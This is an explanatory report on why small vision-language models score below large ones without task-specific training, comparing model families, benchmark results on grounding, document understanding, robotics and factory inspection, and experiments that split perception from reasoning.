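# Why small vision-language models fall behind large ones without task-specific training

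## What a small vision-language model is and what a zero-shot test measures

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can be given a photograph of a receipt and asked for the total, or a picture of a crowded room and asked where the empty chair is. Developers usually release these models in families of several sizes with similar design and training. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, ranges from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, from Google DeepMind, accepts images in its versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The small models run on hardware without enough memory for the large ones, but they usually give more wrong answers. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much of the difference comes from size.

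Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count largely determines how much memory the model takes. At two bytes per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 takes 8 gigabytes and the 27-billion version takes 54, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Compressing each parameter to about half a byte reduces those figures to 2.6 and 14.1. Researchers define "small" differently, but a ceiling of about 10 billion parameters works well enough if the exact size is also given. Even the exact size can be ambiguous. The smallest model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 5 billion parameters in total, but its developers count 2.3 billion as "effective" and name the model after that number.

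### From image to answer

Most current models share a design that the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes as a vision encoder, a connector and a language backbone. Suppose we give the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 a photograph of a desk and ask, "What colour is the mug beside the laptop?"

The software first resizes the photograph to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches (64 rows of 64), each 14 × 14 pixels. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects what the patch shows and what surrounds it. The connector, a much smaller network, averages the vectors in blocks of 4 × 4, which leaves a 16 × 16 grid, and converts each averaged vector to the length the language backbone uses. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*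 (2026) gives the resulting count as 256 visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model processes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.

The 256 visual tokens now join the question's tokens in a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for Qwen2.5-VL, an older Qwen family, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. The language backbone, an ordinary language model with some further training, then generates the answer one token at a time, ideally starting with "blue", and computes each token from everything before it.

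The backbone receives the photograph only as those 256 vectors. Each one covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a mug 40 pixels wide takes up only part of one or two squares. Gemma 3's developers acknowledge that at this fixed resolution text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear, and they offer an optional step that crops the image and encodes the pieces separately.

Other model families set the visual token budget differently. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's connector merges only 2 × 2 patches into each visual token, and the number of tokens grows with the image. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the backbone. Gemma 4 offers five limits, from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens. Its 12-billion-parameter model departs from the usual design by dropping the encoder and passing raw 48 × 48 pixel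 patches through a single matrix of 35 million parameters.

### How training puts the parts together

Developers usually start with a vision encoder already trained to match pictures with captions and a language model already trained on text. When they combine the two, they usually train only the connector at first. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team froze the encoder and the language model and trained the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition. They then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens, a mixture of text, web documents with pictures, visual questions and grounding (finding the object in an image that a description refers to, usually by giving a box around it).

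The next stage is visual instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of an image, a question and a good answer, drawn from many tasks. This turns a network that can continue a document into one that responds to requests. The Qwen team used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. They then trained the smaller models to imitate the text answers of stronger ones (distillation) and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

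Academic experiments shorten the training sequence. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) went straight from connector training to visual instruction tuning, first on 574,000 single-image examples and then on a mixture of 309,000 multi-image examples and 150,000 of the single-image ones. Some newer releases blur the stages. Qwen advertises "early fusion" training for Qwen3.5-4B, meaning that the model trained on image and text tokens together from early on, though it still has a separate vision encoder.

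### What shrinks when the model shrinks

One might expect a family's 4-billion model to be a scaled-down copy of its 30-billion model in every part. In many families it is not. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, list the encoders of four families, and the Gemma 4 developers give theirs:

| Family | Model sizes | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.4B, identical weights |
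| Molmo 2 | 4B, 8B | 0.4B |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B | 0.3B |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B, 30B, 32B, 235B | 0.4B |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B to 14B, and 30B | 0.3B |
| InternVL3.5 | 38B, 241B | 5.5B |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3B, 4.5B | 0.15B |
| Gemma 4 | 26B, 31B | 0.55B |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | none |

InternVL3.5, a model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, best shows the proportions of vision and language parameters, because *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately. Between the 1B and the 14B model, the vision encoder stays at 0.3 billion parameters while the language backbone grows from 0.8 to 14.8 billion. The encoder is more than a quarter of the smallest model and 2% of the 14B one. The backbones in LLaVA-OneVision, an older family, span an even wider range, and the model tables in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2024) list the same type of encoder with backbones of 0.5 billion and 72 billion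 parameters.

Developers do this because enlarging the vision encoder often improves results only slightly. In one test in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1.7 billion when paired with a 6.4-billion-parameter backbone. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, however, a larger encoder gave the best scores on visual questions.

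*EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of grounding, puts the pattern more strongly, stating that the visual encoder is the same across sizes in the Qwen family. The same claim is true of Gemma 3, whose developers froze one encoder and used it in all three models, so a given image yields the same encoder output in each. It is nearly true of Qwen3-VL, where the encoders differ in size by 0.1 billion parameters. Because the encoder kept training alongside each backbone, even two Qwen3-VL encoders of the same size can have different weights. The claim is false for the two largest InternVL3.5 models and for Gemma 4, where the small models have a different encoder from the large ones.

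### Comparing sizes within one family

If Qwen3-VL at 4 billion parameters scores below Gemma 3 at 27 billion on some test, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from the smaller backbone, because the encoder, the number of visual tokens, the training data and the release date also differ. Comparing two sizes of Qwen3-VL removes many of these other differences, which is why most studies of size compare models within one family. Saxena and colleagues write that this "reduces, but does not eliminate, confounds".

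The amount of training data is an easily overlooked confound when comparing small and large models. The Gemma team trained its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens, the 12-billion model on 12 trillion and the 4-billion model on only 4 trillion. A performance gap between the largest and smallest of these therefore reflects differences in both size and training data. Distillation tends to narrow the gap, because the small models learn from a stronger one.

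Image handling can differ as well. Gemma 4's developers report their main vision results at 1,120 visual tokens per image and a second set at 280. If someone runs a small model at 280 to save time and compares it with a large model at 1,120, the gap will reflect image resolution as well as model size.

Mixture-of-experts models are hard to rank by size because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so each has both a total size and an active size. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and needs the memory of a large model, but only 3 billion are active for each token. It is therefore larger than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by total size but smaller by active size.

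Training the models oneself gives a stricter comparison than using released models. Endo and Yeung-Levy attached the same type of encoder and the same connector design to Qwen3 language models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and gave all four the same visual training data. This isolates the effect of the language model far better than comparing released models does. However, each Qwen3 model had already been trained separately on text, and the resulting systems are research models that nobody deploys.

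### What "zero-shot" means

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes four ways of getting a model to do a task. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only a plain-language instruction. A one-shot test adds one worked example to the prompt, and a few-shot test adds several. None of these three tests changes the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, the experimenter changes them by training the released model further on examples of the task before testing it.

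A zero-shot test of a vision-language model is therefore simple. Saxena and colleagues, for example, gave each model the image, the question and the answer options, told it to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and took the most likely token at every step. They also switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers. Qwen3.5-4B has thinking mode on by default, so two zero-shot tests of the same released model can give different scores if only one of them switches it off.

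The harder problem is that "no training on the task" describes only what the tester did. The developer may already have trained the model on the task extensively. *The Prompt Report* (2024) quotes an early caveat from the GPT-3 paper that terms like "zero-shot" leave open whether a model learns a task afresh or recognises patterns from its training. Today's vision-language models are often clearly recognising patterns from training. RefCOCO, the standard test of grounding, is a collection of photographs with phrases that each pick out one object. The Qwen team lists RefCOCO and its two sister sets among the training data for Qwen3-VL. The team presumably used only the portions meant for training, but a "zero-shot" RefCOCO score for Qwen3-VL still measures a model that has been trained on the same task with similar material.

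Test items can leak into training data too. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a search of one training corpus against 62 evaluations flagged 0.19% of the documents as overlapping, mostly with tests that take their images from the same sources as common training sets. Even this small share could matter. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which limited leakage inflated scores, especially for larger models. If that also holds for images, part of a zero-shot gap between a small and a large model could come from the larger model's better memory of the test. Developers do filter for leaked items, but the Gemma 3 team warns that some risk remains even after its own filtering.

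A zero-shot score depends on the model's architecture, all its training data, the prompt and the settings. It is the right measure for someone who wants to download a model and use it today. But it is weaker evidence of what a network of a given size can learn, because a low score may only mean that the developer didn't train the model on that task.

### Scoring a box

The score on multiple-choice questions is the share of correct answers. Grounding needs a rule for deciding when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Zhan and colleagues, following earlier work, count a prediction as a success when its IoU is above 0.5.

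Suppose the true box runs from (100, 100) to (300, 300), in pixels. Its area is 200 × 200 = 40,000 square pixels. If the model draws a box of the right size but 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 150 × 200 = 30,000. The two boxes together cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, subtracting the overlap so that it isn't counted twice. The IoU is 30,000/50,000 = 0.6, and the prediction passes. If the box is 100 pixels off instead, the overlap falls to 20,000, the combined area rises to 60,000, and the prediction fails with an IoU of 0.33.

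For a sideways shift of *d* pixels, the IoU here is (200 − *d*)/(200 + *d*), which drops to 0.5 at about 67 pixels, a third of the box's width. The rule therefore allows larger pixel errors on large objects than on small ones. A 50-pixel shift of a box only 100 pixels wide gives 0.33, which fails. Errors in two directions lower the IoU further: shifting the original box 50 pixels right and 50 down gives 22,500/57,500 = 0.39.

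A success rate based on this threshold treats very different mistakes the same way. A model that boxes the wrong chair scores 0 and one that boxes the right chair 100 pixels off scores 0.33, but both count as failures.

A model's score can depend on the format of its answer as well as its content. Qwen3-VL gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image, so the true box above becomes (125, 167) to (375, 500) in an image 800 pixels wide and 600 high. Converting these coordinates back to pixels gives the correct IoU, but comparing them directly with the pixel box would give a perfect answer an IoU of only 0.23.

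## How far small models fall behind, and on which tasks

RefCOCO no longer separates small models from large ones well. Most of its phrases are only a few words long, such as "the vase on the right", and several recent models pick the correct object more than 90% of the time. *GroundingME* (Li, Li et al., 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and tests 25 models on it, including six sizes of Qwen3-VL from 2 to 235 billion parameters. The results give an unusually complete record of how grounding changes with size within one model family.

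The test has 1,005 descriptions of objects in large, crowded photographs. Detection software proposed the bounding boxes for most of the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions, and annotators corrected both. They mostly chose objects from classes with more than five members in the picture, so that a model could not find the right one by class name alone. The median description has 40 words, and the median object fills 1% of the image. Li and colleagues switched thinking mode off and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded 0.5.

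In 204 of the questions, the model must tell similar objects apart by some detail, such as a number painted on a boat's hull. Another 300 depend on position, either relative to other things or in a count (a flag with five more flags to its right). In 300 more, the object is hard to see, half the time because it is partly hidden and half because it is tiny. The last 201 descriptions contain a deliberate error, so nothing in the picture matches them. The correct response is to give no box, which the prompt explicitly offers as an option.

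These are the percentages correct for Qwen3-VL:

| Size | All | Similar objects | Position | Partly hidden | Tiny | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 21.1 | 44.6 | 11.7 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 0 |
| 4B | 33.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 0 |
| 8B | 31.0 | 61.3 | 26.3 | 56.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 30B (3B active) | 35.7 | 63.2 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 52.0 | 0 |
| 32B | 39.5 | 75.0 | 47.3 | 60.7 | 7.3 | 0 |
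| 235B (22B active) | 45.1 | 69.6 | 49.7 | 72.7 | 35.3 | 0 |

Overall accuracy nearly doubles between the 2B and the 32B model, and the 235B model scores another 5.6 points higher, but the pattern varies widely across tasks.

### Questions about position

Small models fall furthest behind on questions about position. The 2B model answered 35 of the 300 position questions correctly, and the 32B model answered 142. Most of that difference comes from questions about relations between objects, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 61.3%. One such question asks for the beach hut with a grey hut on its left and a blue one on its right. On position questions that involve counting, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 33.3%, and even the 235B model reached only 36.7%. The gap is smaller for telling similar objects apart, where the 2B model's score is 60% of the 32B model's, compared with a quarter on position.

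Position scores rise unevenly with model size. The 4B model, the 8B model and the 30B model with 3 billion active parameters all score between 26% and 30%, while the two models with 22 and 32 billion active parameters score 47% to 50%. Active size looks like a better guide than total size for mixture-of-experts models here, although two such models are limited evidence. Zhan and colleagues attribute small models' poorer grounding mainly to weaker language understanding, which one would expect to show in long relational descriptions.

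### Tiny objects reverse the order

On the 150 questions about tiny objects, the 4B model found 73 and the 32B model found 11, a difference far too big to be chance. This is one of many known cases of inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one of the same family on some kind of question. Li and colleagues point out the anomaly but do not explain it. The size of the vision encoder can't be the reason, since the 30B model gets the best score of all with an encoder as large as those of the 8B and 32B models.

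The tiny objects have a surprisingly large effect on the totals. Without those 150 questions, the 4B model would score about 31%, the 8B model 34%, the 32B model 45% and the 235B model 47%. The gap between the 4B and 32B models would then be 14 points instead of 5.6, and the odd result that the 4B model beats the 8B model would disappear. (That lead is small anyway. When Li and colleagues tried five different prompts on the 8B model, its score varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points.)

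Qwen3-VL at 4B scores 33.9% overall, while the older Qwen2.5-VL at 72B scores 29.6%. The newer model's lead comes from questions about tiny objects, which Qwen2.5-VL almost never found at any model size. On the remaining questions the old 72B model is still ahead, with about 35% to 31%, so a year of progress did not make up for an eighteenfold difference in size there.

The small model's success on tiny objects also depends on a lenient IoU threshold. Across all 300 hard-to-see objects, the 4B model leads the 32B model by 47.0% to 34.0% when the IoU must exceed 0.5. The lead shrinks to 29.7% against 28.3% at 0.75, and at 0.9 the 32B model wins by 19.0% to 11.7%. The 4B model often located the object roughly but drew a loose box around it.

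Comparisons between model families are less informative in this test. Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters scored 0.4%, far below Qwen3-VL at 2 billion, but this gap probably doesn't reflect the models' visual ability. Boxes in an unexpected coordinate format would produce such a score. Gemini 2.5 improved noticeably once Li and colleagues reordered the coordinates in its prompt. They left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 out of the results because no format they tried gave usable boxes.

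### What thinking mode changes

Li and colleagues then repeated the test with thinking mode on for seven models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, and all seven improved. In the paper's tables, the gains range from 1.9 points for GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters, to 7.4 points for the 32B Qwen3-VL. The paper's text instead gives 4.7 points as the smallest gain.

Thinking mode greatly improved scores on position tasks but usually lowered them elsewhere. The 8B model rose from 26.3% to 43.0% on position but fell from 61.3% to 52.5% on telling similar objects apart. The 32B model rose from 47.3% to 70.0% on position and fell from 75.0% to 65.7% on similar objects. Writing out the steps seems to help when a model must work through a chain of relations and hurt when the answer depends on noticing a detail.

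Turning thinking on widened the gap between the 8B and 32B models from 8.5 points to 12.6, as the 8B model gained 3.3 points overall and the 32B model gained 7.4. Li and colleagues did not run the 2B and 4B models with thinking on, so their results don't show whether the smallest models gain anything from it.

More computation at test time raised the top score further. Li and colleagues had the 235B model answer each question 16 times, then had a judge model choose among the answers by comparing their written reasoning in pairs. Accuracy rose from 49.8% by 4.5 points when the 235B model was the judge and by 2.2 points when the judge was a text-only model with 7 billion parameters.

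### False descriptions

Small models do no worse than large ones on the 201 false descriptions, because every model fails on nearly all of them. Every size of Qwen3-VL scored zero. One description is of a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the child in the photograph wears short sleeves and blue shorts. With thinking off, the models drew a box anyway. The best score from any model was 7.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

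Li and colleagues found that people could sort 100 descriptions into true and false ones with 91% accuracy. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-VL's score to 4.5% at 8B, 9.5% at 32B and 5.5% at 235B. The 235B model's reasoning sometimes included the observation that the clothes did not match the description and the possibility that the description contained a mistake, but the model still drew a box around the child.

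Li and colleagues suspected that models never learn to decline because their training data contain so few descriptions that match nothing. To test this, they altered the descriptions in 30,000 examples from RefCOCOg, a sister set of RefCOCO, to make 30,000 false ones. They then fine-tuned the 8B model on five mixtures of 30,000 examples each, with ratios of false to true descriptions ranging from 1:8 to 2:1.

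On RefCOCOg, the released 8B model declined 30.5% of the false descriptions. After training on equal numbers of true and false examples, it declined 94.8%, while its accuracy on the true ones slipped only from 88.2% to 86.8%. On the harder test, it declined 16.4% of the false descriptions after the same training, and 27.9% after training on two false examples for every true one. But with the two-to-one mixture, its score fell from 61.3% before training to 40.2% on similar objects and from 36.0% to 17.0% on hard-to-see ones, and its total fell from 31.0% to 26.0%. Every mixture lowered the total.

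Training data can at least partly produce the missing behaviour in a small model. But the model probably learned something closer to a general tendency to give up than to careful checking of the description against the picture.

### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Qwen3-VL is only one generation. For the generations before and after it, how much models of a given size have improved is a separate question from how far they trail the largest models released at about the same time, because small models can improve quickly without narrowing the gap.

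Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, provide figures for both. They tested 45 open models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on 23,146 examples made from web documents in five European languages. The 13 tasks include transcribing a page, answering questions about it, translating it, and finding elements such as tables and captions. Each task has its own score from 0 to 100, and the overall figure is the plain average:

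| Family | About 2B | About 4B | 7B to 9B | Largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | | | 59.3 | 66.8 (72B) |
| Qwen3-VL | 48.1 | 57.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 (235B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 67.4 (122B) |
| Gemma 3 | | 48.5 | | 57.6 (27B) |
| Gemma 4 | 50.6 | 58.0 | | 65.4 (31B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 62.1 (38B) |

Models of the same size have improved quickly. The older Qwen2-VL 2B scores 35.3, and Qwen3.5 scores 20 points higher at that size. Gemma 4's model with 4.5 billion effective parameters slightly outscores Gemma 3 27B, and Qwen3.5 4B slightly outscores Qwen2.5-VL 32B, which scores 62.5.

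The gap to the largest model has also shrunk, but by less. From Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.5, it fell from 18 points to 12 at 2B and from 9 to 4 at 4B. It barely changed at 8B and 9B, where it was already only about 3 points. Among the Gemma models, the gap at about 4B fell from 9 points to 7.

The scores may overstate how much the gap has narrowed. Some of them compare a model's wording with a single reference answer, so even a perfect reader would score well below 100, and the largest models may be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear. The reference answers also came mostly from Qwen3.5-122B, so a small Qwen3.5 model may get some credit for writing like it. Gabburo and colleagues estimate that Qwen models score 7.8 points higher than others of equal size, and that this advantage is about three times as large on tasks that compare wording with a reference as on the two that do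 not. The Gemma scores don't have this problem, and they show a smaller change.

### One task where the gap opened up

The result was the opposite on layout extraction, in which the model has to box the requested elements of a page. The task is scored by F1 over words. Suppose the reference boxes cover 100 words and the model's boxes cover 80, of which 60 are in both. Precision is then 60/80 = 0.75, recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.67. Gabburo and colleagues chose F1 over intersection over union (IoU) because a third of the reference boxes are a single line of text, and a box that is off by one line would get an IoU of zero.

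At 2B, the score rose from 0.061 for Qwen2-VL to 0.243 for Qwen3-VL, but the small models did not consistently improve from Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.5. The score slipped to 0.237 at 2B, rose from 0.374 to 0.386 at 4B, and fell from 0.446 for the 8B Qwen3-VL to 0.415 for the 9B Qwen3.5.

In Qwen3-VL, the 8B model scored higher than both the 32B model (0.371) and the 235B model (0.382). In Qwen3.5, the 27B model scored 0.611, nearly 0.2 above the 9B model. The mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, scored 0.418, about the same as the 9B model.

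These scores are low partly because the task is ambiguous. A request for "the main title" may fit two things on a page, and Gabburo and colleagues found that the models' answers and the references mostly described different objects. A larger model may be better at guessing which object the reference describes, so I would not attribute the 0.2 difference entirely to a better ability to locate things.

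Within Qwen3.5, the gap between the 2B and 27B models varies widely by task. The 2B model is 1.2 points behind on questions about running text, 2.5 on questions about tables and 4.3 on transcription. It is 24 points behind on translation and on extracting names and other entities, 28 on identifying the type of document, and 39 on layout. The 2B model is nearly as good at reading a page and returning what it says, but struggles when it has to translate, classify or locate what it has read.

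A small model can also excel at one task. Nanonets-OCR-s, a 3B model specialised in transcription, ranked second of 45 models on text extraction with 81.8, behind Qwen2.5-VL at 72B, but scored 19.7 on entities. Gabburo and colleagues report that parameter count alone accounts for 41% of the variance in the average score and model family for 85%. The figure for family is somewhat inflated because many families contributed only one model, whose score a family label fits perfectly.

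Large models were almost as uneven across languages as small ones. Models under 10 billion parameters scored 5.7 points higher in their best language than in their worst, and those above 40 billion scored 5.2 points higher.

### Robots

The tests so far ask models for a box or a sentence. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has models control a robot arm with no training on robot data. At each step, software draws the gripper's axes on the image from the robot's wrist camera and gives the model the distance to the nearest surface in front of the gripper. The model replies with a short line of numbers for how far to move, which way to turn and how wide to open the gripper, and ordinary control software carries out the movement.

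The main results are for Qwen3.8 at 27 billion parameters, which succeeded in 79.4% of attempts across six tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It closed a laptop every time and folded a towel a third of the time. Without either the drawn axes or the distance reading, it never succeeded at any task.

Yi and colleagues then compared Qwen models of 2, 27 and 397 billion parameters with two leading proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. Success rates rose consistently from 2B to 27B, but gains from 27B to 397B were limited. The 27B model already succeeded more than 90% of the time on several tasks, but the best proprietary models still improved on its results, so there was some room for further gains. Part of their lead probably comes from something other than parameter count, such as training data or method.

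With thinking mode switched off, the 27B model's success rate fell from 79.4% to 11.7%. Yi and colleagues ran that comparison only at 27B, but it matters for anyone hoping to put a small model on a robot, which may not have time for long written reasoning.

After fine-tuning on a simulated manipulation benchmark, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 83.3%, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, a policy pretrained on a large collection of robot recordings. Small models can therefore do the task after training, even though the smallest one did much worse without it.

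### Factory inspection

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could run inside a factory, without sending pictures to an outside service. Nine open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 4,510 multiple-choice questions about 410 photographs of objects such as bottles, screws and circuit boards, many of them damaged. The study included no large open model. It compared the nine with GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, but both are the efficient versions of their families and their sizes are undisclosed, so the results show how far the open models are from a good commercial product but are weak evidence about the effect of size.

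Qwen3-VL 4B had an accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. They were nearly equal at naming objects and describing their colour or material (97.6% for Qwen and 98.5% for Gemini). Gemini was better at finding defects in a single photograph, with 86.1% to Qwen's 76.6%, and its lead was wider for objects that take technical knowledge, such as cables and circuit boards (76.3% to 61.3%). Giving the models a second photograph of an undamaged object closed most of the gap, with Gemini at 86.8% and Qwen at 84.9%.

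The spread among the small models was much wider than the gap between the best of them and Gemini. Phi-3.5-Vision, also about 4B, scored 63.4%, 25 points behind Qwen3-VL-4B. The 8B version of Qwen3-VL scored 86.2%, two points below the 4B, doing better on single photographs but worse when it had to compare two.

On questions about things that weren't in the picture, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right option 86.0% of the time and Gemini 97.1%. Yet the same 4B model never declined a false description in the grounding test. Having the right answer among the options evidently makes a false premise much easier to notice.

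When Arunan and colleagues asked for written answers instead, the small models did worse in every category. GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 and had 93.8% agreement with human judges on a sample. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 3.12 and Gemini 3.71. In one example, a model described exposed, frayed copper wires when asked neutrally about defects, but agreed that the same object had no major defects when asked to confirm it.

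### A very small model's errors

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in a still smaller model, comparing SmolVLM2 at 500 million parameters with Qwen2.5-VL at 7 billion. Both are small by this report's definition. Erol also acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 7B model ran in a compressed 4-bit form and the two models have different designs.

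On VQAv2, a standard set of short questions about photographs, the 7B model got 55.6% right and the 500M model 47.8%, a modest gap for a fifteenfold difference in size. The models also made similar kinds of mistakes. In GPT-4o's classification of the errors, which used the questions and answers but not the images, the most common mistake for both models was to recognise the right object but get a detail wrong. On image captions, the 500M model also missed objects altogether. Blurring the images lowered each model's score by 3 points, though with only 100 images, a real difference between the models could easily have gone unnoticed.

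The models differed more when Erol added a negation to questions that both had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 20.8 points for the 7B model and 33.2 points for the 500M model. Most of the difference came from a question asking whether something plainly visible in the picture was absent. On the caption images, the 500M model wrongly answered yes every time, compared with 14% of the time for the 7B model. On VQAv2, the gap in accuracy after negation was only 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

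The caption result deserves some caution because Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared at least one content word with the reference. Some of the answers counted as correct for both models were probably wrong to begin with. Answering yes on every trial is still hard to explain as noise, and a 500M model that accepts whatever a question assumes would be a poor choice for checking that a safety guard is in place.

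## The view that language understanding and reasoning are the limit

On this view, a small model usually gets enough information from the image but fails to use it. Its language backbone misreads a complicated description, loses track of a chain of relations, or lacks the knowledge to draw the right conclusion. This is plausible because the vision encoder often stays almost the same across a model family while the backbone grows many times larger. The fourfold gap between Qwen3-VL's 2B and 32B models on GroundingME's position questions also fits this view. If the view is right, a small model should do much better when something else does its reasoning or when it can reason at greater length, and researchers have tried both.

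### Splitting the job between two models

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses separate models for seeing and reasoning. A vision-language model receives the image and writes a description. A language model then picks an answer using only the description, the question and the answer options.

The first stage uses two kinds of instruction. The generic one is to describe the scenes, objects, relationships, locations and any text in the image. For the question-specific one, the reasoning model reads the question and writes an extra request, for example to pay attention to the length, texture and colour of a man's hair.

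If the reasoning model stays the same while the describing model changes, any difference in accuracy has to come from the descriptions. Qiao and colleagues therefore used accuracy with a fixed reasoner, GPT-3.5, as a measure of perception. They ran the test on MMStar, a benchmark built to exclude questions that a model can answer without the image. To check the method, they used GPT-4o in both roles. It scored 61%, compared with 61.6% when it answered directly, so converting the image to text first barely lowered its accuracy.

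These are the MMStar scores for two open families, as percentages:

| Model | Backbone size | Answering alone | Generic description + GPT-3.5 | Question-specific description + GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 7B | 37.6 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 7B | 38.4 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 13B | 40.4 | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Yi) | 34B | 51.6 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
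| LLaVA-v1.5 | 7B | 33.1 | 34.3 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 13B | 34.3 | 33.6 | 37.0 |

When the LLaVA-NeXT models answer alone, the 34B version beats the Vicuna 7B version by 14 points. When GPT-3.5 answers from their descriptions, the lead falls to 2.3 points with the generic instruction and 3.7 with the question-specific one. The small models score higher when GPT-3.5 does the reasoning, while the 34B model scores 7.6 points lower. Qiao and colleagues concluded that perception in open models is about equal across backbone sizes and that the small ones do worse because their reasoning is weak.

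They then built a system based on that conclusion. They trained a model with a 1.8-billion-parameter backbone mainly to describe images, and used GPT-3.5 to answer questions from the descriptions. The combined system scored 43.3% on MMStar, above the 40.5% of Yi-VL, a 34-billion-parameter model used on its own.

However, the near-tie in perception depends partly on how weak GPT-3.5 is as a reasoner. Qiao and colleagues also gave descriptions from a few of the models to stronger reasoners. With GPT-3.5, descriptions from the 34B LLaVA-NeXT led those from the 7B LLaVA-v1.5 by 5.6 points. With GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B or DeepSeek-V2, the lead was between 9 and 11 points. The two LLaVA models belong to different generations, so size is not the only difference between them.

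A better-controlled comparison uses two describers that Qiao and colleagues trained with the same frozen vision encoder and the same data, but with 1.8B and 7B backbones. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, the 1.8B describer scored 43.3% on MMStar and the 7B describer scored 43.7%. With Llama-3-70B, they scored 42.0% and 45.9%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the gap was 0.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 6.6 with Llama-3-70B. A weak reasoner probably can't use the extra detail in a better description, so descriptions of different quality lead to similar scores.

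Qiao and colleagues also acknowledged that larger LLaVA-NeXT backbones describe images slightly better. In the example about the man's hair, the 34B model described the hair, but the 7B model described his clothes. Following an instruction about what to look at is a language skill, but it determines what visual information reaches the second stage. Endo and Yeung-Levy later ran a two-stage test whose results contradict Prism's finding on perception.

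### How much a stronger reasoner recovers

A more recent experiment allows a rough split of the gap between a 7B model and a much stronger one. In *Be My Eyes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the two models talk to each other. The 7B model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives the image and the question, and the stronger, text-only model asks it for details for up to five turns. The 7B model then gives the final answer based on the conversation.

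One of their reasoners was GPT-4o with its image input switched off, which they call GPT-4. GPT-4o with its image input on was one of the baselines. The same reasoner therefore appears once with a 7B model's eyes and once with its own:

| | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B alone | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| 7B as eyes, GPT-4 as reasoner, no extra training | 62.7 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 30.6 |
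| GPT-4o alone, with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

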